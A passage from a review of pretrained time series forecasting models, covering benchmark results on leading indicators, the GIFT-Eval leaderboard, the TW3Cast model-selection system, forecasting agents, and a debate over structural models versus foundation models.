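Pretrained models have also done well on series unlike those in the usual collections. In *Time Series Foundation Models for Process Model Forecasting*, Yu, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) forecast how often one step in a process would follow another each day, such as a payment after an invoice. They forecast a week ahead for two business processes and two hospital processes. The newest models at the time, including Chronos-2, had average errors 13 to 28% lower than the better of a seasonal naive forecast and XGBoost. The comparison did not include ETS or ARIMA.

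Lower errors did not produce better maps of the processes. For the treatment of sepsis patients, maps built from the forecasts of the three models with the lowest errors accounted for only 4 to 18% of the actual cases. Maps from the seasonal naive forecast accounted for 39%, and those from XGBoost for 75%. Most transitions in this hospital happened on few days, so the median forecast was probably zero for many of them and those steps were missing from the map.

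### Growth curves and leading indicators

Average scores can also hide failures on very simple patterns. In *Foundations without Fundamentals*, Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto on 28 kinds of artificial series. The models continued many of them correctly, and Chronos-2 did well on straight lines, but all three underestimated exponential growth.

They also ignored leading indicators. In one test, the researchers supplied a random walk with an exact copy of it, shifted in time to reveal its future values. Copying the second series would have given an almost perfect forecast, but Chronos-2's error fell only from 1.02 to 0.98 times that of a naive forecast.

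A test on the Delaware River used a real leading indicator. Water takes about 14 hours to travel between two measuring stations 100 miles apart, so the upstream flow helps predict the downstream flow. The researchers compared Chronos-2 with DLinear, a linear model with 840 parameters that they fitted to the data. In a second, artificial test, they gave both models NVIDIA's future share price as an indicator.

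| Data | Model | MASE without indicator | MASE with indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware River | Chronos-2 | 7.16 | 6.74 |
| Delaware River | DLinear | 8.82 | 6.69 |
| NVIDIA share price | Chronos-2 | 10.56 | 9.90 |
| NVIDIA share price | DLinear | 11.29 | 4.29 |

On the river, Chronos-2 outperformed the linear model when neither was given the indicator. When both were given it, Chronos-2 failed to use it and lost that lead, leaving the two models practically equal. Only the artificial test produced a large gap between them. Training Chronos-2 further on leading indicators alone improved its use of them, but training it on all 28 patterns together brought only marginal gains.

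The study did not include TimesFM-3, and Jain and Sen's promotion example does not show whether it would do better. A promotion calendar contains the dates that matter, while with an upstream gauge the model has to work out the delay. When Ebrahim and El-Kotory gave TimesFM-3 the time of year as an extra variable for their simulated seasonal series, its error rose in seven of eight cases.

### The GIFT-Eval ranking

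The best-known public ranking, GIFT-Eval, scores each entry on 97 combinations of dataset, frequency and horizon, and averages its position over all of them. Thierry and Rochet (2026), in *TW3Cast*, calculated the ranking on 14 September 2026 from the published results of 129 entries and their own system, TW3Cast:

| Place | Entry | Average position | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | STRIDE with Synapse | 14.9 | Agentic |
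| 2 | EXAONE-Forecast-Agent | 19.2 | Agentic, method unpublished |
| 3 | TW3Cast | 19.4 | Fixed table of models |
| 4 | LS-MoE | 19.7 | Agentic |
| 23 | Toto 2.0, fine-tuned | 33.8 | Single model |
| 44 | Chronos-2 | 47.2 | Single model |
| 57 | TimesFM-2.5 | 53.5 | Single model |

"Agentic" is the entrants' own label, and they apply it to very different systems. STRIDE trains a small language model on written reasoning about series and feeds that model's internal numbers into a pretrained forecasting model. Synapse combines several forecasting models and adjusts their weights for each forecast. But *RacineCast-1*, which its makers also call agentic, is a fixed weighted average of four pretrained models, with weights of 55%, 20%, 20% and 5%. It took first place when it joined the ranking of 7 July 2026.

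Several companies can claim to lead the ranking at once, because users can filter it by type of model. Jain and Sen put TimesFM-3 first among pretrained models. Earlier in the year, IBM Research announced that its models led two categories of replicable entries, those that ran without training on the test datasets and those that were not agentic.

### TW3Cast

TW3Cast uses a fixed table to choose models for each of the 97 combinations, and it involves no agent or language model. Thierry and Rochet filled in the table by cleaning the training data, fine-tuning copies of three pretrained models and testing all the candidates on the last part of the training period. A single fine-tuned model handles 16 combinations, and an average that includes a fine-tuned model handles 32. Another 22 use an average of general models. The remaining 27 use the winner of a tournament between candidates, with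 a further check on each forecast.

Fine-tuning worked better here than in Jerome and Simon's study, partly because the system discards every fine-tuned model that fails the test. Even so, on the 70 combinations that do not use the tournament, the chosen models' error was typically only 2% lower than the tournament's would have been. By Thierry and Rochet's figures, this raised the system's average rank on those combinations from about 45th to 19th. Many entries have nearly equal errors, so a large difference in rank can matter very little to someone ordering stock.

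People specified much of this procedure, including the pool of models, the rules for removing faulty series and the use of recent data for testing. In the tournament, a model that had trained on the same series had to beat the general models by at least 12%, because its test results were likely to overstate its accuracy. When two candidates were within 3% of each other, the one with more accurate quantiles won. Thierry and Rochet tuned most of these thresholds by choosing values on older data and scoring them on newer data, which would not protect the system if the series changed abruptly afterwards.

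### What forecasting agents do

An agent in the fuller sense is a language model that decides which programs to run, reads the results and decides what to do next. *TimeCopilot*, an open-source example, covers most of the steps an analyst would take:

1. Calculate features of the series, such as its trend and seasonality.
2. Choose candidate methods.
3. Compare them on held-out periods.
4. Produce the forecast with one method or a combination.
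5. Explain the result and answer questions about it in ordinary language.

The user can choose the language model, and the candidates include both pretrained models and other forecasting methods.

Other agents learn from the results of their earlier forecasts. The system in *Self-Evolving Time-Series Forecasting Agents with Episodic Memory and Online Policy Learning* (2026) can use a seasonal naive forecast and five pretrained models. After each forecast, it adds the outcome to its memory and updates its rule for using these tools. The researchers chose the six tools, set how much history each pretrained model receives, and derived the seasonal period from the sampling frequency. The memory starts empty for every new dataset, so the agent does not apply what it learned from one business's data to another's.

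Language models could add most where the relevant information is in text. *GIFT-Eval-CTX* (2026) gave them verified information about future events as structured descriptions of the effects. This substantially improved their forecasts, and the best results came from MoiraiAgent, which can also run forecasting models and write code. However, the benchmark's designers prepared the descriptions in advance, so the test leaves out the work of, for example, learning that a competitor will close a shop and estimating how many of its customers will switch.

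In *CastWorld* (Pan and Yang, 2026), agents have to look for such information themselves and can use 49 general tools as well as specialised ones. Most of the language models tested gathered too little information, and they chose and used forecasting tools poorly, which limited the gains in accuracy. For now, a company will probably get more from an agent if its staff supply the list of promotions and price changes than if the agent has to find them.

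### Structural models or pretrained networks

Some forecasters think agents will make large pretrained forecasting models mostly unnecessary. In *Against Time Series Foundation Models*, shako (2026), a pseudonymous former forecaster at the Federal Reserve, Amazon and Stripe, predicts that general agents will study each problem and fit something close to a structural model. Such a model has separate terms for the trend, the season and other influences, which a person can read and correct. Prophet is a simple example. *Position* (2026) similarly argues for agents that identify how a series is currently behaving and choose a method to suit, because a network trained only on history cannot anticipate interventions and sudden changes.

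The main evidence in shako's essay is that the best pretrained models reduce the error of a seasonal naive forecast by only about a third on a recent benchmark. In shako's view, most series contain little more to learn, and benchmarks favour well-behaved series. The M4 test supports the view that there is little more to learn, since TimesFM-3's MASE was 29% below that of the seasonal naive forecast and AutoARIMA's was already 28% below. But the same limit would apply to a structural model built from the same history. An agent could do much better only by bringing in information from outside the series, and the agents in CastWorld were weak at that.

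Makers of pretrained models base their case on saving labour. In *Time series foundation models can be few-shot learners*, Sen and Zhou (2025) argue that building a separate model for each task is slow and requires expertise. This argument is weaker if agents can build these models cheaply, though a business with 100,000 products would still have to pay for an agent to investigate each one.

The two approaches can also work together. Salesforce, which develops Moirai, has built test cases that a system can forecast accurately only if it uses both the past values and a written description of the context. The top GIFT-Eval systems with public methods use pretrained models as components. Their success does not test shako's prediction, because a test would require agents to build a structural model for each series and forecast a period that begins after every competing model has been released.
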